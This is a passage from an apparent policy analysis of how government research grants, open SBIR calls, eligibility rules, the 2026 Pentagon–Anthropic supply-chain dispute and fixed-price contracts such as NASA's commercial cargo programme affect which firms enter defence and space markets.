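This has both benefits and drawbacks for a newcomer. In a later version of the work, Belenzon and Cioaca argue that combining research and production can deliver higher quality at a lower total cost when the research firm is able to produce. Many start-ups lack that ability. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025), in *The Private Value of Innovating for the Government*, measured how share prices moved when firms won research contracts. The gains depended on future production contracts only where the awards were noncompetitive and went to large firms or to firms that handled both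 research and production. Both studies cover only listed companies, so they cannot directly show what happens to start-ups. Still, they suggest that an agency using this kind of contract gets more private research for its money, mostly from firms that were already well placed.

### The CHIPS Act and the government's stake in Intel

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provides grants to build chip factories in the United States, with no general promise to buy what they produce. Most of the money was going to Intel, Micron, Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung, all established manufacturers, while other firms received smaller awards. A start-up would have struggled to use a subsidy of this type, given the scale of investment involved. Intel alone was investing more than $100 billion in its American sites. The Act could therefore bring more production to the United States without adding a firm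 at the frontier of chipmaking.

Intel won about $7.9 billion in CHIPS grants, plus $3.2 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme to supply secure chips to the Department of Defense. By August 2025 it had received only $2.2 billion of this. The Trump administration then agreed to release the remaining $8.9 billion in exchange for 433.3 million new shares, a 9.9% stake.

The deal eased the conditions on Intel's subsidy, because the government gave up its right to reclaim the first $2.2 billion or share in the resulting profits. It did not increase the subsidy, so Intel's rivals were no worse off in cash terms. But the government now gains when Intel's shares rise, while it continues to buy chips, award subsidies and control exports, so competitors have reason to wonder whether they will get equal treatment. The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters,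 but officials can still encourage customers to choose Intel. According to *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026), a Commerce Department lawyer told the company to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

Another term may make it harder for a firm to enter chipmaking by buying Intel's factories. If Intel's ownership of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%, the government can buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's shares trade well above that price, so selling control of the foundry would dilute existing shareholders, which would make Intel less willing to sell.

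In late 2026, an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, was still suing the board and the Commerce Department over the deal, alleging that the directors gave in to extortion. According to court documents that WIRED reported on in November, the department's lawyer warned Intel's finance chief not to think of the offer as a negotiation. The board's minutes describe the proposed terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won improvements, including immediate payment. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

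Whatever the court decides, other firms have learned that the government may set new terms for a grant it has awarded but not yet paid. Intel had the resources to dispute such terms, but a start-up that had already ordered equipment because it expected a grant would have had to accept almost any terms.

### Conditions that favour each instrument

In theory, a grant and a larger order can give a firm the same incentive at the same public cost. Suppose a firm sees a one-in-five chance of developing a product for $10 million, and success would bring an order worth $40 million before development costs. The expected return is $8 million, so the firm stays out. A $3 million grant lowers its own cost to $7 million and makes the attempt worthwhile. The government could instead add $15 million to the order, which raises the expected return to $11 million. It would pay the extra amount only one time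 in five, so this also costs $3 million on average. But a firm can respond to the larger order only if it can find the full $10 million in advance, and many start-ups, unlike Texas Instruments, cannot pay for development themselves.

Grants therefore work best where a small sum is enough to test an idea and investors or private customers are ready to take over the funding if it works. They also suit an agency that cannot yet describe what it wants, which was the premise of the Air Force's open competitions. Howell's results support making many small awards to young firms and first-time applicants rather than a few large ones. They also suggest that an agency should not exclude a firm for being majority-owned by investors.

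Purchases work better than grants when an agency can specify and test the performance it needs, and when its orders will make up much of the early market. They help an industry most if costs fall steeply with volume and private buyers want the same product, as happened with integrated circuits. To bring in newcomers, the agency must also be willing to buy from firms without a track record. It can pay as the work progresses so that firms with little cash survive until delivery, but it then loses some money if they fail.

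When commercial demand far exceeds the government's, neither research grants nor purchases have much influence over the industry as a whole. In 1980, when the government accounted for around 10% of the integrated-circuit market, the Department of Defense began a programme to develop high-speed military chips. It planned to spend a little over $200 million in six years. The programme ran for ten years, cost nearly $900 million and missed its objectives, which Mowery attributes to the dominance of commercial products. The Pentagon's agreements with AI companies equal about 0.4% of leading developers' revenue, so its position is much weaker than it was in chips. The agreements could still create a market for a specialised military product that private customers do not want.

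An implied promise of production work is most useful when research and manufacturing are hard to separate and the agency cares more about the product than about the number of suppliers. If the agency also wants newcomers, it can fund research at several firms and let them compete for the production order. But the firms will probably spend less of their own money on research, because a research contract no longer carries an implied promise of production work.

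## Writing the call for proposals

The wording of a call for research proposals affects who applies. An agency can specify the product it wants, which favours firms that already make something similar, or it can invite firms to propose whatever they think it could use. An open invitation lets a company with a civilian product apply even if no official has heard of it, but officials may receive many proposals they have no use for.

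Established suppliers sometimes help to choose the topics of specified calls. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) reports that several defence bodies, including the Air Force and the Missile Defense Agency, invite suggestions from prime contractors, the large firms that hold the main weapons contracts. A start-up that has never dealt with the agency is unlikely to be asked for suggestions.

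### The Air Force's two kinds of call

The best evidence comes from the US Air Force, which began running both kinds of SBIR call side by side in 2018. Under specified topics, it requested particular technologies, such as a conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft, while under open topics it gave no direction about the technology. Howell and colleagues obtained the Air Force's records, including unpublished scores for losing applicants. The data cover 21,365 proposals from 6,701 firms between 2003 and 2019. The main analysis uses 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award.

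The open calls attracted different firms from the calls that specified topics. In the main sample, 9.7% of open applicants had already raised venture capital, compared with 2.3% of applicants for specified topics. About 20% of open applicants were in the San Francisco Bay, Boston or New York areas, compared with 12% of the others, and 11% had held a defence contract, compared with 16%. Open applicants were also slightly smaller and younger on average, although the age difference was not statistically significant.

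Open awards were easier to win but worth less. The Air Force funded roughly one in two open proposals and one in six specified ones. A firm that won an open award received about $50,000 for three months' work and had to deliver only a report on whether the Air Force could use the firm's technology. A specified award paid $150,000 for nine months.

### Comparing firms on either side of the cutoff

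The study uses regression discontinuity, the same comparison of near-winners with near-losers that Howell made for the Energy Department's awards.

Three evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The proposals with the highest total scores win, up to the number the budget allows. In an open topic with enough money for 130 awards, the firms ranked 130th and 131st have almost the same score, but only the 130th gets $50,000.

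The method would fail if evaluators could move favoured applicants above the cutoff. Howell and colleagues found no sign of this. Applicants did not cluster just above the cutoff, and firms on either side of it had similar records before the award. The main estimates include applicants further from the cutoff but give them less weight. A comparison using only the two ranks on either side of the cutoff gave similar results.

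### What the awards changed

The table shows how winning changed a firm's chance of each outcome by January 2023, in percentage points.

| Later outcome | Share of all firms in the sample | Effect of an open award | Effect of a specified award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence contract outside SBIR, above $50,000 | 16.6% | +11.4 | −8.6 (not significant) |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | +12 | −0.6 (not significant) |
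| Patent | 11.2% | +8.9 | −8.7 (weakly significant) |
| Two or more further SBIR awards | 3.1% | about zero | +9.3 (weakly significant) |

Of every 100 firms that won an open award, about 11 got a defence contract that they would otherwise have missed. This is the study's closest measure of entry to government supply. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction, because the reported significance level implies a 95% range of roughly 2 to 21 percentage points. The estimate also falls to about 7 points when the analysis includes all 21,365 proposals, many of them from previous winners.

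Winning an award on a specified topic mainly helped firms win more SBIR awards. Critics call firms "SBIR mills" when they rely on a succession of these small research contracts and sell little outside the programme. In 2019, only about a quarter of the Department of Defense's SBIR winners had not won in the previous three years, compared with about half at the Department of Energy. This difference may partly explain why Howell found better results from the Energy awards.

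### Separating openness from the firms it attracts

Open calls may have done better only because they attracted younger, investor-backed firms. If so, the Air Force could have kept its specified topics and advertised them in Silicon Valley. Howell and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways.

Adjusting for each firm's age, size and technology made little difference to the results, but the estimates differed between older and younger firms. An open award raised the chance of a defence contract by an estimated 18 percentage points or so for firms older than the median of four years, but by only 4 points for younger ones. It raised the chance of venture funding by about 18 points for younger firms and 5 for older ones. These estimates are rough because each group is small, but they suggest that the contract result does not depend on young firms, while the venture result may.

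Howell and colleagues also compared the specified topics with one another, treating a topic as loosely specified if its proposals varied widely in content. Winning a tightly specified topic reduced a firm's chance of patenting, and the effect of winning a loosely specified one was about 7 percentage points higher. The pattern for defence contracts was similar but weaker, and it was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for firm characteristics.

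The most convincing test covers 507 firms that had applied for specified topics and later applied for an open one. Winning an open award raised their chance of a defence contract by about 15 percentage points, after adjustments, while specified awards had almost no effect on the same group. The effect on venture funding was no longer significant.

Openness itself therefore probably helps firms sell to the military, including firms that already knew the SBIR programme. Howell and colleagues calculate that unmeasured differences between applicants could explain at most about half of the gap in later contracts and venture funding between open and specified awards. Attracting different applicants also benefits an agency that wants new suppliers, though it makes the effect of openness harder to measure.

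### Anduril as an example of entry

Anduril, a venture-backed company founded in 2017, makes hardware and software for the military. Howell and colleagues report that its first US government contract was an open Air Force award in 2019. By the end of 2023 it had won at least $756 million in contracts from the Air Force, the Navy and Special Operations Command. In 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and one other company over Boeing and Lockheed Martin to continue work on a new drone.

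Anduril's case shows that an open award can be a new firm's first step into defence, but it doesn't show that the firm needed the award. Anduril had investors and was building products for the military, so it might well have found another way in if it had ranked just below the cutoff. It is also famous because it succeeded, whereas only about one in six firms in the main sample had won a defence contract worth at least $50,000 outside SBIR by January 2023.

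### The Small Business Technology Council's objections

The Small Business Technology Council, a trade group for small technology companies, criticised an earlier draft of the study at the Air Force's request. It suspected that many open winners already had venture backing and would have raised more money anyway. The later version adjusts for earlier venture funding and finds very similar effects.

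SBTC also noted that firms in specified topics were more than twice as likely to win later defence contracts (32% compared with 15%). The higher rate is weak evidence of the award's effect, because applicants for specified topics were more likely to have sold to the military before, and those who narrowly lost did about as well as those who narrowly won.

Another complaint was that awards made between 2017 and 2019 had not had time to mature. In the later version, which follows firms for at least three years, the estimated effect on defence contracts rose from 7.5 to 11.4 points, and on venture funding from 5.4 to 12. The extra time may not be the only reason, because the two versions also treat previous SBIR winners differently.

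SBTC has a stronger objection to how the study measures success. It prefers to count Phase III contracts, which continue work from an earlier SBIR award using money from outside the programme. Howell and colleagues count any later defence contract, whether or not it involves the same technology. For example, the rocket company Aevum won a $50,000 open award in July 2019 and a $4.9 million launch contract two months later, which left little time for the first to lead to the second. The study compares firms that narrowly won an award with firms that narrowly lost, so it avoids crediting awards with contracts that firms would have won anyway. But this comparison cannot show that the military adopted the technology the award paid for, so the results are better evidence of market entry than of adoption.

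SBTC's own figures are also inconclusive. They show that the value of Air Force Phase III contracts fell by a third in the first three quarters of fiscal year 2021, after the Air Force had moved most of its SBIR money to open topics. Clouse reports in *AFWERX, SpaceWERX open new SBIR/STTR solicitations following reauthorization* that the Air Force had 438 such contracts worth $8.1 billion by fiscal year 2025. Neither set of figures separates open-topic awards from specified-topic awards.

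The study does not address SBTC's legal objection. Once a firm has won an SBIR award, an agency can give it a Phase III contract without further competition. This is easier to justify if the firm has already beaten rivals offering the same kind of product. In an open call, a drone maker may have competed mostly against software companies, so it can win a drone contract without competing against another drone maker. An open call that helps one new firm enter the market could therefore keep the next from competing for the contract.

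### What specified calls do better

A specified call works well when an agency knows what it needs and has a buyer ready. The Defense Logistics Agency, for example, bases its topics on needs its staff report from the field. Specified awards can also lead to larger orders. Ascendant Engineering Solutions won a $149,000 award in 2016 to work on gimbals, which are pivoting mounts, and a $7.5 million Air Force contract for them in 2018. Specified calls also suit technology with no civilian use, because few firms will have developed it without being asked.

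Proposals from open calls can be harder to evaluate. Smaller defence agencies told the National Academies committee that they struggled to find qualified reviewers and received many proposals that did not fit their needs. Even a good proposal may have no obvious buyer. Not every small agency had this trouble. The chemical and biological defence programme received 12 to 30 proposals for an open call, about as many as for a specified topic, and ran two open competitions in 2024. The committee concluded that open calls seem to work better in large services such as the Air Force.

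An agency can also take a middle course and specify the problem but not the solution. Newsroom America's *DHS Opens 27.1 SBIR Pre-Solicitation With Three New Research Topics* (2026) describes a November 2026 call from the Department of Homeland Security that shows the difference. In one topic, the department asks for technology that can tell real people from deepfakes online. In another, it asks for a way to find out whether bacteria came from a laboratory, but it also names the sequencing method, which could exclude a firm with a different approach. Results from loosely specified Air Force topics give some support to the middle course.

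### From a small award to a production contract

A firm can complete a successful SBIR project and still be far from production, because it must find a military buyer that can pay from its own budget. Howell and colleagues found that winning a second-stage award, worth $300,000 to $2 million, had no effect on the outcomes they studied.

Congress tried to close this gap in the *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), which created "strategic breakthrough" awards of up to $30 million over four years. A firm must have won a second-stage award before and must match the new award in full with new money. At the Department of Defense, at least a fifth of the matching money must come from the department itself, outside the first two SBIR stages, so a firm that receives the full $30 million needs at least $6 million more from the department. A senior official must also commit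 to including the product in the department's budget plans.

These conditions should make production more likely, but few newcomers could meet them. The awards also take money from the rest of the programme. The law reserves 3.2% of agencies' external research budgets for SBIR, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). Agencies can spend up to 0.5 percentage points of that on these awards, so almost a sixth of SBIR money could go to firms already well established in the programme.

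### The SBIR lapse and the rules in late 2026

The same law revived SBIR after its authority expired on 30 September 2025. Congress had been arguing about repeat winners, among other things. In the Congressional Record's *Small Business Innovation and Economic Security Act* (2026), Senator Edward Markey said earlier proposals would have automatically excluded more than 50 firms. The Senate passed a compromise without that exclusion in March 2026, and President Trump signed it on 13 April. The law extends the programme to 30 September 2031 and lets agencies carry unspent 2026 money into 2027.

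The lapse probably hurt newcomers more than previous winners. Agencies could not make new SBIR awards, but they could still sign Phase III contracts with firms that had won before. The *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Q&A* (2026) from AFWERX, the Air Force's innovation office, explains that the authority to sign Phase III contracts never lapsed.

Since October 2026, every agency that runs an SBIR programme has had to limit how many proposals a firm can submit per year, per call or per topic. Autonomy Global's *Show Me The Quan!* reports that the Department of Defense chose one proposal per topic, whether open or specified. This is unlikely to restrain an SBIR mill, because the department released more than 90 topics right after the programme resumed, according to Inside Government Contracts' *SBIR/STTR Is Back and the Department of War Is Wasting No Time* (2026), and a firm with enough staff could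 have submitted a proposal for each. The limit also changes little for open calls, since the department already allowed only one proposal for each. The Department of Health and Human Services instead set a department-wide limit on each firm's annual total, according to NIH's *Notice of Information* (2026). That limit could do more to restrain frequent applicants.

The Air Force's AFWERX program says it will replace fully open calls with "focused" open topics, which name a gap in the military's capabilities and accept different ways of filling it. It also plans to make more second-stage awards. The focused topics may make it easier to find a buyer for each project. But the best results in the Air Force study came from small first-stage awards in fully open calls, and there will be fewer of these awards for companies whose products meet needs the Air Force has not yet noticed.

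## Deciding who may bid

An agency's eligibility rules exclude some firms before anyone compares prices or products. A firm may be unable to accept the standard contract terms, may lack a security clearance, or may run its software on a cloud service that the agency has not approved. The agency may also have barred it by name. These rules protect secrets and public money, but they favour firms that already comply, because a newcomer must pay most of the cost of complying before it earns anything from the government.

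### Contract terms, clearances and cloud approval

Contract law is the most general barrier. Private customers rarely ask for anything like the accounting system that a cost-plus contract requires, so a software company that sells mostly to businesses must decide whether gaining the government as a customer justifies setting up a compliance department. The cost varies too much by firm and contract for a single figure to be useful.

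A company that wants to do classified work also needs a facility clearance, in addition to clearances for its employees. A government agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor the company, and the sponsor must have classified work for it to do. This is difficult for newcomers, who often can't win such work without already having the clearance. Anthropic's Top Secret clearance took 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the company's lawsuit against the government.

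The wait may cost more than the paperwork. A 20-person start-up that spends $250,000 a year on each employee would spend $7.5 million during an 18-month wait, although it could earn some of that back from unclassified work.

Cloud software needs a separate approval. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services for the whole federal government, and the Department of Defense adds its own scale of "impact levels". Claude received FedRAMP High approval and defence levels 4 and 5 in June 2025, the highest available for unclassified work. In GAO's 2024 review of FedRAMP, cloud firms put their costs at between a few hundred thousand dollars and several million. Cloud providers and the department also test each new Claude model before it goes into operational use, so a developer that releases a model every few months faces the delay repeatedly.

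Approval also doesn't guarantee that users get the full product. The department's GenAI.mil platform gives staff access to several companies' models, but one official complained that users could not build agents on it or connect it to their inboxes. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the official, using a paid Claude subscription at home, did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, but a firm with a better model may gain little from that advantage if users can't see the difference on the approved network.

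Newcomers can avoid some of the wait by working through a firm that already has approval. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models spread through the Department of Defense because the company integrated them with software from Palantir, which already had approval for classified operations. In early March 2026, Google, OpenAI and xAI were not yet on classified systems. Second Front specialises in helping technology firms meet the requirements of secure Pentagon networks. These partners make entry faster, but they gain influence over which newcomers reach the customer.

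A Senate bill would add requirements for companies with defence AI deals worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to disclose their security practices and who has access to their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), report national security incidents within 72 hours, and certify at least every 90 days that their disclosures were still accurate. Most start-ups would fall below this threshold until they grew.

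### What AI companies thought of the department as a customer

Many commercial AI firms want the department's business anyway. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed business decision-makers at AI firms that varied in size, maturity, location and defence experience, then interviewed some about the reasons for their answers. The survey asked how much respondents valued quick awards, negotiable intellectual property rights and contact with the product's users. It also covered barriers to entry, lethal uses of AI and whether defence work might harm a firm's image.

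The firms generally saw the department as an attractive customer despite its contract law and procurement practices, which Bowne ranks among the most significant obstacles to working with it. They preferred negotiable contracts that the department awarded promptly and that let them revise the product along the way. Regulations with no commercial equivalent put them off, as did fixed requirements. Their dislike of fixed requirements makes sense for machine learning, where developers often find out what a system can do only by building and testing it. Bowne recommends wider use of other transaction agreements.

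Defence contracts attract companies partly because they can lead to work with other parts of the government and reassure private clients that a product is safe, according to Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, a Reuters story.

Bowne's evidence consists of opinions, so it cannot show how many firms would have entered under different rules. Executives with no interest in defence were probably less likely to take part in the study, which would make the department look more attractive to the industry as a whole than it was.

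The rules have changed since 2023, partly in the direction Bowne recommended. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum making other transaction agreements and simplified competitions for commercial products the default for new software programmes, which made defence contracts easier for commercial firms to accept. In January 2026 he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. This created a new ground for ineligibility, because a developer that limits how customers may use its models might be unable to sign.

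### The 2025 prototype agreements

In July 2025 the department announced awards of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. The companies were to develop AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, for national security missions.

In its June 2025 notice, the department described OpenAI's award as a prototype other transaction agreement. Anthropic described its own award the same way, although news reports called the awards contracts. According to the notice, the department committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the award's maximum.

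This type of agreement allows the department to award the four companies production work without a new competition, if it chose them competitively and their prototypes succeed. A developer that was not selected in 2025 could then miss the production orders too. The law permits these awards but does not require them, so the four companies have no right to production work.

The four companies may also have gained an information advantage. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit. The agreements allowed the companies to receive test datasets, briefings on military missions and threats, and plans for future AI adoption. The companies would also advise the department on its AI strategy. A rival bidding for the next project would have had no such briefings and no part in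 shaping the strategy. The government redacted much of the material, so outsiders cannot tell how much information was shared.

The department then expanded the agreements through amendments. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026 provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, which direct operations. According to The Intercept, the prototypes became the basis of the AI tools now on the department's classified networks. The 2025 selection therefore led to operational use, even if the department never uses the production shortcut.

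The department still let other companies into the market. In May 2026 it announced agreements with eight companies, not including Anthropic, to put AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. (DW counted seven at the time, without Oracle.) Only OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, had a connection to the 2025 awards. Of the other five, Reflection is a start-up that makes open-source AI, and the rest were already among the largest technology companies in the world.

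### The dispute with Anthropic

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

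The department held that the government, acting within the law, should decide how the military uses its tools, and that no supplier should have a veto. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael added that Anthropic could alter its models and might disable them during a military operation. He wrote that the company had sought a role in approving operational decisions, and cited an occasion when its leadership questioned a contractor's use of Claude in military operations. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and had confirmed before the department took action that it did not object to that use.

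On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms, and it refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could do no business with the company. In early March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days.

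Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that definition, that the government had retaliated against it for its public criticism, and that it should have had a chance to respond first. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. The ruling struck down that designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, but it left the department free to choose another supplier.

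On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. The majority read that law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic had shown that it could not access a model already running on the department's systems. The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot keep using old versions indefinitely. It also found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's views on AI policy. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deceptive and subversive acts, whereas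 Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly.

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, since it has overturned similar rulings that favoured the government three times since 2018. As of early December 2026, the exclusion from the department's systems remains in force.

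Exclusion threatens other firms more than losing an agency as a customer does, because it also stops them from selling to that agency's contractors, at least for work on the agency's systems. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the appeals court the panel's reading gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The government's concern is also reasonable, since a commander needs to know that software will work in the middle of an operation. But under the ruling, a start-up that wants to limit how the military uses its product takes on a risk that a more accommodating competitor avoids. That risk may deter a firm with few private customers from bidding.

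### Which large companies gained

Anthropic's biggest competitors benefited immediately. OpenAI reportedly completed its deal for classified networks on 27 February, the day of the Trump and Hegseth announcements, and Google and xAI soon reached their own agreements. All three were the obvious replacements because they already had strong models and prototype agreements with the department.

They may not have had to give up every limit on use. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that a version of the contract released to the outlet included a request for a model with "minimal refusal rates", but that OpenAI and the department both say this was a draft. The government blacked out the entire section on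 oversight in OpenAI's February amendment, so it is hard to judge how far OpenAI's terms differ from those Anthropic wanted.

Replacing Claude took more than six months. On 10 September, after the 180 days had passed, Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The work on Palantir's systems, including Maven, had moved months earlier. The military kept using Claude in the meantime. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that, after Hegseth had announced the ban, US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets.

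The experience suggests moderate lock-in. The department could not stop using Claude as soon as its leaders wanted, but it replaced most of its use of Claude within about half a year because other companies had comparable models. Michael said military users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude, though he had reason to present the change as a success because he wrote the memorandum against Anthropic. He also said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, whatever the merits of the dispute.

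Some government agencies still wanted Anthropic's newest technology. According to news reports that the California court cited, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Department of Defense, began using the company's Mythos model in April 2026. Anthropic had released the model for defensive cybersecurity work. If those reports are right, an exclusion may be hard to enforce fully against a supplier whose product is ahead of its rivals'.

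### Smack, EdgeRunner and the number of frontier developers

The dispute also drew attention to much smaller firms. In April, Stone reported that two defence start-ups, Smack Technologies and EdgeRunner AI, had received a surge of meeting requests and inquiries about possible contracts. Investors who had shown no interest before were calling too. Smack had 19 employees. Its chief executive, Andrew Markoff, said the military was asking for more demonstrations and for ways to move faster. Second Front's chief executive also reported a big increase in demand.

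These accounts come from executives with something to sell, and meetings do not guarantee orders. Besides getting meetings, Smack raised $61 million in August, according to *Smack Technologies raises $61m* (Dina, 2026). *Smack Technologies lands new deal for AI prototype* (2026) reports that in October the company won an other transaction agreement from US Special Operations Command for a prototype to help plan joint military campaigns. Smack may also be able to use the production shortcut.

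It is uncertain how much of this Smack owes to Anthropic's exclusion. Defense One (2026) reported in March that Smack had raised $32 million. Funding rounds usually take weeks or months to arrange, so Smack had probably attracted serious backing before the dispute became public. It might have won the October agreement anyway, and the dispute more plausibly sped up Smack's entry than caused it.

Smack calls itself a "frontier lab for national security", and it may become the best in the world at planning military campaigns with AI, but it is far from competing with OpenAI or Google on general models. The two sums it has announced total $93 million, far less than the most expensive training runs cost, and orders from Special Operations Command would be unlikely to make up the difference.

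The exclusion therefore affected the two kinds of entry differently. It gave the department a wider choice of suppliers but added no developers to the AI frontier. At the start of 2026 the department relied on one company's models for its classified work, and by May it had agreements with eight companies. Smack and perhaps other small firms got a chance to supply military applications. But OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic were all building leading models before the dispute began, and Anthropic continued to do so without the department's business.

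## Setting the price and sharing the risk

An agency's price terms affect which firms bid as well as who pays for an overrun. A supplier on a cost-plus contract needs little capital because the government reimburses its costs as the work goes on, but the supplier has to prove those costs. A fixed-price supplier has less to prove but must be able to survive a loss.

### How price terms select firms

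Government auditors expect a cost-plus supplier to prove its costs by recording employees' hours by project and dividing rent and other overheads among its contracts by a consistent method. Established defence contractors have run such systems for decades. A software start-up whose engineers switch between products several times a day would have to change how it works before it could bill the government. It would also gain little from being efficient, since a fixed fee stays the same however cheaply the firm does the job. This makes such contracts unattractive to newcomers, who often compete by being cheaper.

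Fixed-price contracts reward companies that can keep costs low, but they also favour those with enough capital to absorb an overrun. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of costing $100 million and a 20% chance of costing $200 million, for an average of $120 million. A large company can bid $125 million and expect to make a profit over many such contracts. A start-up with $50 million in capital would have to bid $150 million to be sure of surviving the higher cost, so it would lose on price even though it is just as efficient.

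The start-up could also gamble by bidding $112.5 million, which undercuts the large company. It would break even on average at that price because it can't lose more than its $50 million. If the bad outcome happened, the start-up would go bankrupt and the agency would have no product. A fixed price moves risk to the supplier only up to the amount the supplier can lose.

### NASA's commercial cargo programme

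NASA used fixed prices with young companies while limiting its losses if one failed. In 2004 President George W. Bush decided to retire the Space Shuttle once it had finished building the International Space Station, which would then need another source of supplies. NASA set aside $500 million to help private companies develop one, according to its history of the programme, *Commercial Orbital Transportation Services* (Hackler and Wright, 2014). In August 2006 it chose SpaceX, which was four years old and had never reached orbit, and Rocketplane Kistler, which was planning a reusable rocket.

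NASA and each company agreed on a list of milestones, such as passing a design review or raising a certain amount of private money, and a fixed payment for each milestone. NASA paid when the company reached the milestone. If the work cost more than the payment, the company covered the difference.

The companies also had to invest alongside NASA. *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* (Zapata) puts NASA's payments to SpaceX at $396 million and the company's investment at $454 million. Together, these funds paid for the Falcon 9 rocket and the Dragon cargo capsule.

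Rocketplane Kistler could not raise the private money its agreement with NASA required. NASA ended the agreement in October 2007, having paid about $32 million of a possible $207 million, and four months later chose Orbital Sciences as the replacement. Paying by milestone had kept NASA's loss small. But the change replaced a less established company with one that dated from the 1980s and had already worked with NASA on an experimental spaceplane. Orbital then invested about $590 million of its own money. Requiring private money is a useful test of whether anyone else believes in a company, but a company with a good design can fail it if investors are avoiding rockets at the time.

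NASA also bought a service instead of hardware. Under a traditional cost-plus contract, the government owns the rocket or capsule. In the cargo programme, NASA paid for deliveries and the companies kept their vehicles. In December 2008, about 18 months before the first Falcon 9 flew, NASA ordered 12 flights from SpaceX and eight from Orbital, with each company to deliver a total of 20,000 kg. Zapata puts the price per flight at $133 million for SpaceX and $238 million for Orbital, which makes the orders worth about $1.6 billion and $1.9 billion. SpaceX's order was four times its development award, and it gave the company a customer to show investors while the rocket was still unproven. Hackler and Wright report that SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, later said the company would probably be "limping along" without NASA's support.

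Because NASA was buying deliveries, the companies were free to change how they made them. After Orbital's own rocket failed in 2014, it launched its capsule on another company's Atlas rockets three times, with no change in the pricing terms. Delays also cost NASA less than they had with the Shuttle, because NASA had to fund the Shuttle's workforce and facilities every year, no matter how rarely it flew.

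NASA did keep some of the risk, paying almost the full price even when a cargo launch failed. Its total development spending could also rise, because it had fixed the price of each milestone but could add more of them. It spent about $800 million on development instead of $500 million, partly because it added milestones for extra testing.

### What the Falcon 9 comparison shows

SpaceX developed the Falcon 9 for about $300 million, a figure NASA verified. In 2010 NASA reported that its cost model predicted the same rocket would cost $4.0 billion with a traditional approach, or $1.7 billion with more commercial assumptions. SpaceX had also spent about $90 million on the smaller Falcon 1, which contributed to the Falcon 9. Even including all of that, the actual cost was about a tenth of the higher prediction and just under a quarter of the lower one.

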